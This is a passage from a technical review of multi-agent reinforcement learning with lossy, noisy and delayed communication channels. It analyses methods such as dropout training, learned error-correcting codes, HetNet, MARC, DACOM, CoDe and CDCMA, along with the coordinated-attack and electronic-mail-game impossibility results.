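| No messages | 5.2 | 71.2 | 6.2 | 11.1 | 7.2 | 17.5 |

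Scores in the top row fall sharply, but the bottom row is odd. Agents that use no messages should score the same on any channel, yet with three agents they score 5.2 on a perfect channel and 71.2 under heavy loss. Perhaps these agents trained with zeros in place of messages and then received real messages in the test, which would make the perfect channel unfamiliar to them. If so, 71.2 is the better baseline for three agents. By that baseline, messages added less than five points for the team that trained with all of them, and the dropout teams did no better than agents without communication.

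The six-agent results are easier to interpret. With 11.1 as the baseline, the team trained on every message loses all of its benefit, while dropout at 0.2 retains 93% and the priors method 92%. Dropout and the priors method are equally robust by that measure, but the priors method is ahead because it plays much better to begin with. Dropout lowers the clean score to 54 points below that of the team trained on every message.

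With nine agents, teams trained with a dropout rate of 0.2 fail under heavy message loss, while teams trained at 0.5 hold up better. This fits the earlier point that agents rarely experience complete silence in training. The six-agent result doesn't fit, because the team trained at 0.2 held up well even though it had lost all five messages at once in only 0.03% of training samples.

A prior that matches the deployed channel helps further. In Cooperative Navigation, the score under medium distance loss rose from −127.6 with the generic prior to −98.0 with the matched one. However, each method was trained only once and tested on 100 episodes. Scores vary widely between episodes (one score, 134.7, has a standard deviation of 89.9), and another training run could change the ranking of methods with similar scores.

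### Predicting through a gap

If the receiver can predict how the situation develops, it can do more than repeat old information. Talli and colleagues built such a system for one sensor and one controller, under the name HR3L. The sensor sends a list of features $\phi(s_t)$ in place of the raw state. Training chooses features for which a single matrix $M$ predicts the next features, and a vector $w$ the reward:

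$$\phi(s_{t+1})\approx M^{\top}\begin{pmatrix}\phi(s_t)\\ \alpha(a_t)\end{pmatrix},\qquad r_t\approx w^{\top}\begin{pmatrix}\phi(s_t)\\ \alpha(a_t)\end{pmatrix},$$

where $\alpha(a_t)$ encodes the controller's action. The idea comes from homomorphisms between decision processes, which are maps from a large process to a smaller one that preserve rewards and transitions. The features can leave out any detail of the state that affects neither.

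When an update fails to arrive, the controller computes a new estimate by multiplying its last estimate and its own last action by $M$. It repeats this at every step until an update arrives and corrects the estimate. Each repetition adds some error, and training reduces the build-up by fitting predictions over five successive steps.

The two sides train in rounds. The controller learns a policy for the current features, then sends its actions and rewards to the sensor. The sensor uses them to improve the features and sends back $M$ and $\alpha$. The two sides need this exchange only at the end of a round, unlike in methods that pass a training signal back through the channel at each update. The experiments assume that the exchange is reliable.

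Talli and colleagues tested HR3L on 25 simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole to making a humanoid walk. Their Gilbert–Elliott channel dropped 1% of messages in its good state and 40% or 70% in its bad state, which lasted ten steps on average. The overall loss was about 4.5% or 7%. They compared HR3L with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, which worked directly from the raw state. PPO lost more than 30% of its performance in ten tasks. HR3L lost less than 5% in nine of those and about 20% in the tenth. HR3L failed to converge on three tasks and did slightly worse than PPO on a fourth.

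PPO could not predict a missing state, so the result shows that prediction helps, but not that this kind of encoding is the best way to predict. A controller with a recurrent network, which can carry information from step to step, would have been a harder comparison. Moving from one controller to a team is also a large step, because a team member in an outage has to guess what its teammates are doing, while a lone controller knows every action that affects the state. Talli and colleagues leave the multi-agent case to future work.

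### Coordinated attack and the electronic mail game

Buffers and predictions help a receiver that has missed a message, but the sender still doesn't know whether the message arrived. In the coordinated-attack problem, two generals camp on opposite sides of an enemy. They win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone loses his army. They can communicate only by messenger, and the enemy may capture any messenger.

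General A sends general B the message "attack at dawn". Even if it arrives, A doesn't know that it did, so B sends an acknowledgement. B doesn't know whether the acknowledgement arrived, so A must acknowledge it in turn. Suppose some plan guarantees that neither general ever attacks alone, and that it leads to an attack after some smallest number $n$ of deliveries. Whoever sent the last message can't tell whether it arrived, and so attacks either way. The other general must then attack even without receiving it, because the plan forbids attacking alone. That makes $n-1$ deliveries enough, which contradicts the choice of $n$. The plan must therefore have them attack even if no message arrives, or never attack.

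Each delivery adds one level of knowledge. After the first, B knows the plan; after the second, A knows that B knows, and so on. Common knowledge requires all the levels to hold at once, so no finite number of deliveries can produce it. Halpern and Moses, in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge*, prove more generally that agents can't attain common knowledge when communication is not guaranteed. Lecture notes from the University of Washington add that if a fact is common knowledge at any point in a run, it already was at the start.

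Rubinstein (1989) attached payoffs to the problem in *The Electronic Mail Game*. Two players usually do best to play safe, but sometimes an opportunity arises that only player 1 can see. If both act on it, each gains $M$. A player who acts alone loses $L > M$, and a player who stays safe when there is an opportunity gets nothing. Player 1's computer automatically reports the opportunity, and the two computers acknowledge each other's messages until one is lost. Each message is lost with probability $\varepsilon$. Each player sees only how many messages their own computer has sent.

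A player 2 who has received nothing plays safe, because there is probably no opportunity. If player 1 has sent a report and received no reply, either the report went missing (probability $\varepsilon$) or the reply did (probability $(1-\varepsilon)\varepsilon$). The chance that it was the report is

$$z=\frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon+(1-\varepsilon)\varepsilon}=\frac{1}{2-\varepsilon},$$

which is more than one half. Acting would bring player 1 at most $(1-z)M-zL$, a negative amount when $L>M$, so player 1 plays safe. Then player 2, after receiving one message and no answer to the reply, faces the same odds against a partner who would play safe with one message fewer. The argument repeats at every count, so neither player acts even after a hundred acknowledgements.

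This result depends on the payoffs, because the chain of reasoning fails at its first step if $L<(1-\varepsilon)M$. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, $M=10$ and $L=5$, acting without a reply has an expected value of up to +1.7, so acting on the opportunity can be an equilibrium. The result also depends on how the players get their information. In *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003), a mediator informs both players in the same way, and they can coordinate on the risky action if the message failure rate is below a limit set by the payoffs. However, *Faulty Communication* finds that Rubinstein's conclusion still holds with more realistic message timing and more than two players.

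### Whether this limits learned teams

A team in a Dec-POMDP maximizes expected return, which doesn't require certainty. Let $M$ now be the team's gain when two agents act together and $L$ its loss when one acts alone. If the sender acts whenever it sees the opportunity and the receiver acts whenever the message arrives, the expected return from an opportunity is $(1-\varepsilon)M-\varepsilon L$. With 20% loss, this is positive as long as $L$ is less than $4M$. If the agents hold back until $n$ further deliveries have succeeded, it becomes

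$$(1-\varepsilon)^n\big[(1-\varepsilon)M-\varepsilon L\big].$$

Waiting for confirmation reduces the return but never changes its sign. Rubinstein's argument also depends on player 1 being able to retreat safely and without loss when no reply comes, which a shared reward rules out. A team member that retreats abandons a teammate who may have received the message and be acting on it, and the loss counts against both.

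The impossibility result rules out a guarantee, so a learned team needs a failure rate that is low enough for the stakes. Repeating messages lowers the failure rate, but less on a bursty channel. If the sender sends the same message on five successive steps, the probability that all five copies are lost is $0.2^5$, or 0.03%, on the independent channel in the table above, and $0.2\times0.8^4$, or 8%, on the bursty one. Acting is then worthwhile for losses up to about $3{,}100M$ on the independent channel and $11M$ on the bursty one.

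Trial-and-error learning may still miss the better policy. When neither agent acts, one that tries acting alone is only penalized, so the team can settle on doing nothing for reasons unrelated to common knowledge.

The common benchmarks differ widely in how sure an agent must be before it acts. In Predator Prey, a catch earns 10 points and a failed attempt loses only half a point, so a predator should strike if its partner is more than about 5% likely to join in. Lost messages there lead to some missed catches but no deeper problem. In Traffic Junction, a collision loses 10 points, so a car that would save a tenth of a point by driving on should do so only when it is more than 99% sure that the way is clear. The meaning of silence therefore matters a great deal. If cars send permission to cross, a lost message causes a delay, but if they send warnings, it can cause a crash. A team that trains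 on a perfect channel has no reason to prefer permissions, and CommNet's cars, whose messages were often close to zero, may well have learned something closer to warnings.

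## Noise in the content of messages

A noisy message arrives on time and in the right format, but some of its numbers or bits are wrong. The receiver may not notice these errors, though it can often tell when a message is missing. Unlike tampering, random noise follows a distribution, so agents can adapt to it during training.

### Gaussian noise and bit errors

When a message consists of real numbers, the usual model adds an independent Gaussian error to each of them:

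$$\hat m=m+n,\qquad n\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

The damage depends on how large the noise is relative to the signal, so the model needs a limit on the signal's power. Without one, a sender could make the noise negligible by multiplying every message by a thousand. *Effective Communications* (Tung, Kobus and colleagues, 2021) scales each message to an average power of 1, which makes the signal-to-noise ratio $-10\log_{10}\sigma^2$ decibels (dB). At 0 dB the signal and the noise are equally strong, and each 10 dB increase reduces the noise power to a tenth.

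When a message consists of bits, the standard model is the binary symmetric channel, which flips each bit independently with probability $p$, the bit-error rate. Gaussian noise causes such flips when a radio sends each bit as +1 or −1 and the receiver keeps only the sign. The rate is then

$$p=Q\!\left(\sqrt{2E_b/N_0}\right),$$

where $Q(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $x$, and $E_b/N_0=1/(2\sigma^2)$ is the signal-to-noise ratio per bit. A few decibels make a large difference:

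| Ratio per bit | Bit-error rate | Chance of an error somewhere in 16 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 6 dB | 0.24% | 4% |
| 3.24 dB | 2.0% | 28% |
| 0 dB | 7.9% | 73% |
| −5 dB | 21% | 98% |

### Learning through a noisy discrete channel

Bits, like other discrete symbols, block the training signal from reaching the sender. This happens because a threshold turns the real number from the sender's network into 0 or 1, and a small change in that number almost never changes the bit.

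In 2016, *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* avoided this problem by applying the threshold only at execution. During training, the channel adds Gaussian noise to the sender's number and maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1 with a logistic curve. The curve has a slope everywhere, so the training signal can reach the sender. The noise also prepares the sender for the threshold by favouring numbers far from zero. With a standard deviation of 2, for example, the noise reverses the sign 40% of the time if the sender uses −0.5 and +0.5 for its two meanings, but only about once in 700 messages if it uses −6 and +6. Senders trained without noise produced values clustered around the centre, while those trained with it produced two separate groups. The paper calls the noise essential for successful training.

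*Communications that Emerge through Reinforcement Learning Using a (Recurrent) Neural Network* (2017) describes a similar effect in a task where a sender guides a receiver to a goal with two continuous signals. The signals became almost binary when training included noise. Without noise they looked irregular, though the receiver still reached the goal in one step.

Freed, Sartoretti and colleagues (2020), in *Communication learning via backpropagation in discrete channels with unknown noise*, found a way to keep the discrete channel in place during training. Their randomised encoding makes it mathematically equivalent to a continuous channel with additive noise. Subtractive dither, a standard technique in signal processing, shows how such an equivalence can arise. Sender and receiver share a random number $u$, drawn evenly from $-\Delta/2$ to $\Delta/2$, where $\Delta$ is the gap between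 the values the channel can carry. The sender transmits the whole number $k$, and the receiver subtracts $u$ again:

$$k=\operatorname{round}\!\left(\frac{m+u}{\Delta}\right),\qquad \hat m=k\Delta-u.$$

The result is $\hat m=m+e$, with an error $e$ spread evenly over the same range whatever $m$ is. With $\Delta=1$ and $m=0.3$, plain rounding gives 0 every time. With dither, the receiver gets values from −0.2 to 0.8 that average 0.3, and if the sender raises $m$ to 0.31, the average rises by 0.01. The training signal can therefore pass back as though the channel had only added noise. In a path-finding task and a search task for several robots, Freed and colleagues report learning speed and performance similar to those of agents that exchange real numbers.

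Noise in training also appears to help agents cope with errors on the deployed channel. *An In-Depth Analysis of Discretization Methods for Communication Learning using Backpropagation* (2023) introduced errors into the messages of a simple matrix game. Agents failed when they trained with the straight-through estimator, which rounds each message but treats the rounding as if it had a slope of one. Every method that added noise during training learned a working protocol, and the noisy logistic unit from 2016 lost no information to the errors. The paper's hypothesis is that noise makes agents try different protocols until they find one that survives errors, whereas the straight-through estimator provides no exploration.

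### Spacing and repetition

Protocols that survive training with noise are likely to resemble error-correcting codes. Suppose two situations call for different actions and their messages differ in a single bit. At a bit-error rate of 10%, the receiver takes the wrong action 10% of the time. Any change to the sender that makes the messages differ in more bits lets the receiver recover from some flips and raises the return, so training favours it. With real-valued messages, training moves the signals as far apart as the power limit allows, for the same reason.

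Repetition is the simplest way to add distance. The sender transmits each bit three times and the receiver takes a majority vote, which goes wrong only if at least two copies flip:

$$3p^2(1-p)+p^3=3(0.01)(0.9)+0.001=0.028.$$

Sending each bit three times and taking the majority value cuts the error rate per bit from 10% to 2.8%, but triples the bandwidth. If the message length is fixed, repetition instead reduces how much the message can convey. Twelve bits can distinguish 4,096 situations, but only 16 if every bit appears three times.

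Standard codes use the extra bits more economically. The (7,4) Hamming code adds three check bits to every four bits of data, and the receiver can correct any single flip among the seven. For a four-bit message, the chance that the receiver ends up with at least one wrong bit is:

| | Bits sent | 5% flips | 10% flips | 20% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No code | 4 | 18.5% | 34.4% | 59.0% |
| Hamming (7,4) | 7 | 4.4% | 15.0% | 42.3% |
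| Three copies | 12 | 2.9% | 10.7% | 35.5% |

### Learning the code together with the policy

An engineer would normally train the agents on a perfect channel and then add a code like this to protect their messages. Claude Shannon's information theory supports this separation. On a single link with long enough messages, a system that compresses data and protects it in separate steps can do as well as any joint design. Agents often don't meet those conditions, because they send a few bits per step and can't wait to collect a long block. Some errors also do more harm than others. Moving a robot one cell up instead of two does little harm, while moving it down instead of up does more, but a standard code protects against both mistakes equally.

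Tung and colleagues compared joint and separate designs in a task with a guide and a scout. The guide sees a grid with a treasure on it. The scout sees nothing and chooses among 16 moves based on the message it receives from the guide. Each message uses the channel seven times, just enough to send a four-bit move in a Hamming code. In the separate design, a learner trained without noise picks the moves, and the Hamming code protects them. The joint design trains the guide and scout together over the noisy channel without prescribing a code.

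The jointly trained pair found the treasure in fewer steps than the separate design on all three channels tested, which were binary, Gaussian and bursty (where the noise occasionally becomes much stronger). It still needed fewer steps when the separate design gave similar moves neighbouring codewords, so that a decoding error would tend to produce a nearby move. The Hamming code assigns exactly 8 of the 128 possible received messages to each move, but the learned code divided them very unevenly. In one illustrated run with a 20% bit-flip rate, the scout still made a move close to the best one after two of the seven bits had flipped.

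However, a planner that always took the shortest path and sent its moves with the plain Hamming code did better than the joint design. Tung and colleagues attribute this to the limits of their networks and the difficulty of learning under noise. Better planning helped more on this task than a better code. The result supports joint learning over one particular separate learner, but not the broader claim that standard codes are inferior.

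They also removed the grid and trained a sender and receiver only to transmit data. The learned codes needed between 1.24 and 3.70 dB less signal than the Hamming code on average, depending on the learning algorithm. Some of that gain may have come from letting the learned sender use any real number, while the Hamming code used only +1 and −1.

Whether learned messages beat a standard code also depends on the noise level. In *Learning-based physical layer communications for multi-agent collaboration*, Mostaani, Simeone and colleagues (2018) had two agents try to reach a goal on a $4\times4$ grid at the same moment, each knowing only its own position. One team reported positions with a standard (7,4) code, and another learned its own seven-bit messages. The standard code did well when 5% of bits were flipped. At higher rates, the learned messages did better after enough training, and at 20%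 the team using the standard code got worse as training went on. This is plausible given the table above, where the code fails on 4.4% of messages at a 5% flip rate and 42.3% at 20%.

The learned messages left out information the partner didn't need. With six-bit messages and no noise, they conveyed almost 30% less information about the sender's position than a full report would. The sender often used the same message for cells at a similar distance from the goal. Messages differed in more bits when confusing two positions would hurt performance, as when one of them was close to the goal. This pattern is known as unequal error protection.

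The task was a poor test of the value of messages. Tung and colleagues point out that agents trained without communication could earn more on it than the learned scheme did. For example, two agents that can count steps could wait beside the goal and enter together on the sixth move. The learned team's share of retained benefit, as measured earlier, would be negative.

Joint learning therefore looks most useful when messages are short, noise is heavy and some errors do much more harm than others. At low error rates, a standard code corrects most of the errors and is easier to maintain. An engineer can replace it with a stronger one if the channel gets worse, whereas a jointly learned code is part of the policy and may need retraining.

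### HetNet: three kinds of noise in a mixed team

*Heterogeneous Policy Networks for Composite Robot Team Communication and Coordination* (Seraj, Paleja and colleagues, 2026; first published in 2024) studies teams whose members have different sensors and abilities. Its system, HetNet, gives each class of robot its own encoder and decoder. A sender encodes its internal state as bits, the channel flips some of them, and the receiver decodes the messages and combines them with learned attention weights.

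The noise tests use a $5\times5$ grid with a hidden prey. Two agents can see only the cell they occupy, and a third can capture the prey but sees nothing, so it depends on messages. They are 16 bits long. Three models set the bit-error rate:

- Under static noise, the rate follows the formula for $p$ above and is the same on every link.
- Under range-based noise, the signal-to-noise ratio is divided by the distance between the two agents.
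- Under type-based noise, the ratio is multiplied by 0.8 on links between different classes of robot.

With static noise at 3.24 dB, the team did 4.57% worse than on a perfect channel. Seraj and colleagues call this a poor signal-to-noise ratio, but only 2% of bits flip at that level, less than half the lowest non-zero rate in the rendezvous experiments. A Hamming (7,4) code would fail on fewer than 1% of blocks at that rate, so a standard code might have done as well. Type-based noise was only slightly more harmful, as expected, since at 3.24 dB the factor of 0.8 raises the error rate from 2.0% to 3.3%.

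Range-based noise did much more damage, even at high signal-to-noise ratios. Seraj and colleagues conclude that the system is sensitive to noise that varies during learning. But the range-based model also adds more noise on average, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of variation from that of a higher error rate. At a nominal 3.24 dB, for example, two agents four cells apart have a bit-error rate of 15%. The model also understates the effect of distance. In the physics the paper cites, signal strength falls with the square of distance, but the formula divides by distance alone. Squaring the distance would raise the 15% error rate to 30%.

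Below 0 dB, the team needed nearly as many steps as HetNet does without communication, which is roughly 20. That baseline comes from an earlier paper that used an older training algorithm, which the new one beats by at least 24% on the small maps. A team trained with the new algorithm but without communication might need fewer than 20 steps, in which case the messages would help less than this comparison suggests.

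HetNet also outperformed CommNet, TarMAC and two other methods on a perfect channel, by about 6% in the closest case. The noise tests compare HetNet only with itself, over three training runs. They show that a team can learn to work with moderate noise, but provide no evidence that HetNet tolerates noise better than other designs.

### MARC: a compressed channel

*Robust and Efficient Communication for Multi-Agent Learning* (Pina, De Silva and Artaud, 2026) presents MARC, which trains agents to send more informative messages. Each message is a list of ten numbers, produced with attention. During training, an extra network predicts each agent's next observation from earlier observations and messages. Its squared error is added to the training loss, so messages that improve the prediction lower the loss. The paper justifies this with a theorem that knowing the previous message cannot increase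 uncertainty about the next observation. The theorem is correct, but it would hold for any extra variable, even a random one, so the case for MARC depends on the experiments.

Pina and colleagues tested MARC on top of two standard learning methods, VDN and QMIX. They compared it with VDN and QMIX without messages, and with CommNet, TarMAC and the newer MASIA. The tasks included StarCraft battles, Traffic Junction with ten cars and a version of Predator Prey that penalises agents that try to catch prey alone. At the two highest penalties, only MARC and CommNet teams succeeded. All these comparisons used a perfect channel.

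In a further experiment, the "lossy channel" is a compression step. The discrete cosine transform, common in image compression, rewrites the message's ten numbers as ten weights on cosine waves. The sender transmits only some of the weights (six at 40% compression), and the receiver reconstructs an approximate message from them. Performance fell as compression increased, though on one task a VDN team with compressed messages still did much better than VDN without messages. The experiment did not test any of the rival communication methods.

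This kind of loss is much easier to handle than noise because it distorts the same message in the same way every time. The transform is also linear, so agents that train with it can learn to put the important information into the six weights that get through. In effect, they have an error-free channel for six numbers instead of ten. The results are therefore useful evidence about limited bandwidth, but provide little evidence about random errors.

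The extra training loss could even make messages more vulnerable to random errors. In one StarCraft battle, it shrank the range of message values from about ±10 to about ±4. The entropy of the messages, a measure of their spread, fell from 2.07 to 1.28. Pina and colleagues interpret this drop as less ambiguity, but dividing every message by 2.5 would lower this kind of entropy by $\ln 2.5\approx0.92$ without making any message clearer. On a channel that adds Gaussian noise of fixed size, this scaling would also cut the signal-to-noise ratio by about 8 dB.

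## Delayed messages

A delayed message arrives as the sender wrote it, but the situation it describes may have changed by then. Take a row of nine cells in which a prey runs one cell to the right at each step. A scout can see the prey, but a hunter in cell 5 cannot. At step 0, the scout reports that the prey is in cell 3. The report takes three steps to arrive, and by then the prey is in cell 6. The hunter should move right, but it acts on the report and moves left. After that step, the prey is three cells away. If the hunter had ignored the report and stayed put, the prey would be two cells away.

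A hunter that knew the report's age and the prey's speed could work out that the prey is now in cell 6. If it didn't know the age and delays ranged from one to five steps, the prey could be anywhere from cell 4 to cell 8, so moving left, staying or moving right could each be correct.

Old information does less harm when it describes something that changes slowly. In Bansal and Gangwani's navigation task, an agent's target cell stays the same until the agent reaches it, and agents still reached 65.8% of their targets when a fixed latency made the information 10 to 15 steps old. With random offsets of at most 10 steps, they reached only 52.2%, perhaps because agents keep changing direction when older and newer instructions alternate.

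### Waiting within a step

Some delays are shorter than the time between two decisions. An agent that acts every 100 milliseconds and gets its messages after 30 can simply wait for them, but it then acts 30 milliseconds later on an observation that is ageing too. Yuan, Chung and colleagues (2022), in *DACOM*, let each agent learn how long to wait. They show that value estimates that ignore delay are off by at least

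$$\sum_{i,j}\mathbb E[V_h(m_{ij})]\,P(l_{ij}\ge d_i)+\mathbb E[V_d(D)],$$

where $V_h$ is what a message is worth, $l_{ij}$ the time it takes to arrive, $d_i$ the time agent $i$ waits, and $V_d$ the cost of all the agents' late actions $D$. A longer wait reduces the first term, because fewer messages come too late, and increases the second.

Suppose a message is worth 4 points and each millisecond of waiting subtracts 0.05 points. If arrival times follow a normal distribution with a mean of 30 milliseconds and a standard deviation of 10, an agent that waits 45 milliseconds gets 93% of its messages and gains about 1.5 points. If the mean is 70 milliseconds, the agent has to wait 85 milliseconds to get the same share, and it loses half a point. No waiting time gives a net gain in that case, so the agent should act at once.

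In DACOM, a network called TimeNet sets how long an agent waits for messages, based on the agent's observation and its record of recent delays on each link. The waiting time is part of the action, so the critic evaluates it together with the move, and training adjusts both. A buffer keeps the latest message from each teammate, so an agent has messages to use even if it doesn't wait.

In a predator–prey game, Yuan and colleagues set the mean delay to 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of a step. DACOM earned the highest reward among the methods compared. Above 70%, its messages were nearly useless, and it did about as well as agents that never communicate. Methods that ignored delay did worse than those agents. A fixed limit on waiting also prevented the worst losses, but at a mean delay of 10% one method did worse with the limit than without it, because some useful messages arrived after the limit.

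Part of DACOM's lead may not come from TimeNet. Three of the methods it was compared with route messages through a central node, and they were assigned longer delays for the round trip, such as 40% of a step when the mean delay between agents was 30%. The comparison with ACML under fixed waiting limits is better evidence that learning the waiting time helps, because ACML's agents exchange messages directly.

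### Arrival several steps later

An agent can't wait for a message that takes several steps to arrive, because it has to act in the meantime. The survey *Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls communication delay important but little studied. It describes one method for a fixed delay that uses a recurrent network to accumulate information from several late messages.

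*CoDe* (Song, Lin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes fixed delays from varying ones. With a fixed delay, all the messages an agent has at a given step are equally old. With a varying delay, they date from different moments and can arrive out of order, so the receiver keeps the message with the newest timestamp from each teammate and discards older ones that arrive later.

CoDe changes both what agents send and how they combine it. The sender adds an "intent", a vector trained so that a second network can predict the sender's next few actions from it. Another training term keeps successive intents similar, so that an old one is still roughly valid. A hunter that learns "the scout is following the prey to the right" can use this for longer than a cell number. The receiver uses attention to weight each message by how well the sender's intent matches its own. It then multiplies each weight by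 $\gamma_T^{\Delta t}$, where $\Delta t$ is the message's age and $\gamma_T$ is below 1. With $\gamma_T=0.9$, a message five steps old keeps 59% of its weight. The weights no longer sum to one after this, so an agent that has received only old messages relies more on its own observation.

Song and colleagues trained their agents without delay and added it only in the tests. These are the percentages of StarCraft battles won under fixed delays:

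| Map | CoDe, 3 steps | Best rival, 3 steps | CoDe, 5 steps | Best rival, 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1o_2r_vs_4r | 60.8 | 63.1 (NDQ) | 52.3 | 55.1 (T2MAC) |
| 1o_10b_vs_1r | 59.3 | 55.3 (T2MAC) | 49.8 | 46.7 (NDQ) |
| 5z_vs_1ul | 67.7 | 66.8 (MAIC) | 68.6 | 61.3 (MAIC) |
| 5m_large | 33.7 | 39.6 (NDQ) | 29.7 | 25.4 (NDQ) |
| 1c4z_vs_1ul | 72.0 | 61.1 (TarMAC) | 64.0 | 56.4 (TarMAC) |
| 2s3z_vs_1ul | 89.3 | 43.1 (TarMAC) | 87.3 | 32.8 (TarMAC) |

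The first map is the battle in which a scout guides two fighters against four enemies; in the second, the scout guides ten units against one enemy. Counting two further tests with varying delays, CoDe has the best mean in 20 of 24 comparisons, but many of its leads are smaller than the spread between training runs. Its largest lead is on 2s3z_vs_1ul, one of three maps that Song and colleagues designed. Most rivals already struggled on those maps without delay, so the lead there mainly reflects better play in general. The results under delay also leave out QMIX, the only rival that doesn't use messages, so they can't show whether late messages were still better than none. In a preliminary test of existing methods, Song and colleagues found that late messages could be worse than none.

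On four of the six maps, CoDe did better when delays varied around three steps than when every delay was exactly three. Song and colleagues attribute this to the age discount, which can't favour one message over another if all are equally old. A simpler explanation is that varying delays give the receiver fresher information. When delays have a mean of 3 steps and a standard deviation of 2, some messages overtake earlier ones. The receiver keeps the newest, so its information is about 2.2 steps old on average (if delays are independent and rounded to whole steps). The discount contributed little. Under varying delays, removing it lowered the win rate by 4 to 5 points on three maps, while removing the intent-based attention lowered it by 8 to 27.

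### Messages in flight as part of the state

Value estimates and most learning algorithms rely on the Markov property, meaning that, given the current state and the agents' actions, the past provides no further information about what happens next. Delay breaks this property because messages sent earlier but not yet delivered can affect what happens next. For example, suppose the hunter and prey are in the same positions in two games at step 2, with the hunter in cell 5. If the next step brings a message naming cell 3 in one game and cell 7 in the other, the hunter will move left in the first game and right in the second.

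Gao, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Communication Gain and Delay Cost Under Cross-Timestep Delays*, restore the property by adding the missing information to the state. Let $\mathcal B_t$ be a buffer that contains every message on its way, with its arrival time. The augmented state is $\tilde s_t=(s_t,\mathcal B_t)$. When the agents act and send new messages $m_t$, the environment draws a delay for each, and the buffer changes by a fixed rule:

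$$\mathcal B_{t+1}=F(\mathcal B_t,m_t,d_t).$$

The rule removes the messages that have arrived and adds the new ones. Since the delays $d_t$ don't depend on what the agents do, the next augmented state depends only on the current one and on the agents' current actions and messages. If delays come in bursts, as losses do on a Gilbert–Elliott channel, the state must also record whether the network is congested.

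Under this result, an action has a well-defined value despite the delay, but that doesn't help an agent choose an action, because no agent can see the buffer. The buffer is also large, holding up to $8\times7\times5=280$ messages with eight agents and delays of up to five steps.

### Gain against silence, cost against a timely message

With values well defined, Gao and colleagues score a late message by comparing it with two alternatives. The first is no message at all. Let $Q_i^{(+j)}$ be agent $i$'s expected return if it uses messages from $j$ alone, and $Q_i^{(0)}$ its expected return if it uses none. The communication gain is

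$$V^g_{ij}=Q_i^{(+j)}(\tilde s,a)-Q_i^{(0)}(\tilde s,a).$$

The second alternative is the message that $j$ would deliver if there were no delay. An extra critic, trained for this purpose, estimates the value of each of $i$'s actions given a message $m$. A softmax turns these values into probabilities $\tilde\pi_i(m)$, with better actions more likely. The delay cost is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the probabilities under the timely and the late message:

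$$V^c_{ij}=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\tilde\pi_i(m^{\text{timely}})\,\big\|\,\tilde\pi_i(m^{\text{late}})\big).$$

The score combines the two, with a weight $\lambda$ to convert from units of divergence (nats) to units of return:

$$c_{ij}=V^g_{ij}-\lambda V^c_{ij}.$$

Suppose the timely report would give the hunter probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 for left, stay and right, while the late one gives 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The divergence is 0.86 nats. If the gain is 0.5 and $\lambda=1$, the score is −0.36 and the message isn't worth requesting. Lowering $\lambda$ to 0.3 raises the score to +0.24, which makes the message worth requesting.

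It is unclear whether the cost belongs in the score. An agent deciding whether to use a late message cannot choose a timely one instead, so the gain over silence should be enough to decide. The method also computes this gain from the late message, so the gain already reflects any harm the message does, and the cost term penalises the same staleness again. Gao and colleagues describe the score as a heuristic and offer evidence from experiments. On 1o_2r_vs_4r with long delays, agents trained with a moderate $\lambda$ did better than agents trained with $\lambda=0$ or a very large $\lambda$. The cost term may help because the estimates of the gain contain errors, and penalising old messages filters out some that only appear useful.

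Deployed agents cannot compute either part of the score, because both depend on information available only in training. The cost requires the timely message, and the gain comes from a critic that takes in other agents' observations and actions. The agents instead use a network trained to predict the score.

### The bound on lost return

Gao and colleagues also prove a limit on what delay can do to one receiver that uses one sender's messages. Let $\Delta_t$ be the divergence at step $t$ between the receiver's actual action probabilities under the timely and the late message, and let $R_{\max}$ be the largest possible reward. In the revised version of the paper, the bound is

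$$J^{\text{timely}}-J^{\text{delayed}}\;\le\;\frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\sqrt{\tfrac12\Delta_t}\Big].$$

The square root comes from Pinsker's inequality, which limits how far two sets of probabilities can differ when the divergence between them is small. The fraction in front is the most that a different choice at one step could change the return from then on. The sum adds this up over all steps.

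With rewards between −1 and 1, a discount factor of 0.99 and a constant gap of 0.02 nats, the fraction is 200, the square root is 0.1 and the discounted sum of steps is 100, so the bound is $200\times0.1\times100=2{,}000$. But every return lies between −100 and 100, so no loss can exceed 200. The bound is informative only if the gap is below 0.0002 nats. With the same 0.02-nat gap and the discount factor of 0.96 used in the navigation experiments, the bound is 125, while the largest possible loss is 50.

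The bound is so loose because it assumes any changed action could ruin the rest of the episode. It gives a reason to reduce the gap in training, since a gap of zero means no loss, but it guarantees nothing about performance at realistic gaps.

Measured gaps are about this size. Gao and colleagues report a related quantity, computed by replacing all of a receiver's messages at once, that averages from 0.02 nats under short delays to 0.09 under long ones. These averages are smaller than those for the methods they compare against. A small gap is ambiguous, though, because an agent that ignores its messages has a gap of zero, and steps on which no message arrives also count as zero in the average.

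### Requesting, forecasting and weighting

The system built around the score, CDCMA, works in three stages.

1. **Partner selection.** At each step, an agent predicts the score for every teammate from its own observation and the messages that have just arrived. It requests a message from those with a positive score.
2. **Forecast-based messages.** Each sender that gets a request predicts its teammates' actions and the resulting change in its own observation, then repeats this for $H$ steps. It encodes its past and predicted observations together in one message. The scout would in effect send "cell 3, then 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8".
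3. **Weighted aggregation.** The receiver combines the messages that arrive with attention weights proportional to $\bar c_{ij}\exp(\beta\,q_i\cdot k_{ij})$. The exponential is the match between query and signature, as in TarMAC, and $\bar c_{ij}$ is the score predicted when the agent made the request. Two messages that match equally well but have scores of 0.2 and 0.8 get 20% and 80% of the weight.

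The agents don't know how long a message took to arrive, so a hunter with the scout's forecast still has to work out which of the six cells is the current one. The stored score doesn't help, because the agent predicts it before the delay is known. A message that took one step can therefore get the same weight as one that took five. The design also assumes that no message is permanently lost and that requests arrive instantly, although a real request would cross the same slow network.

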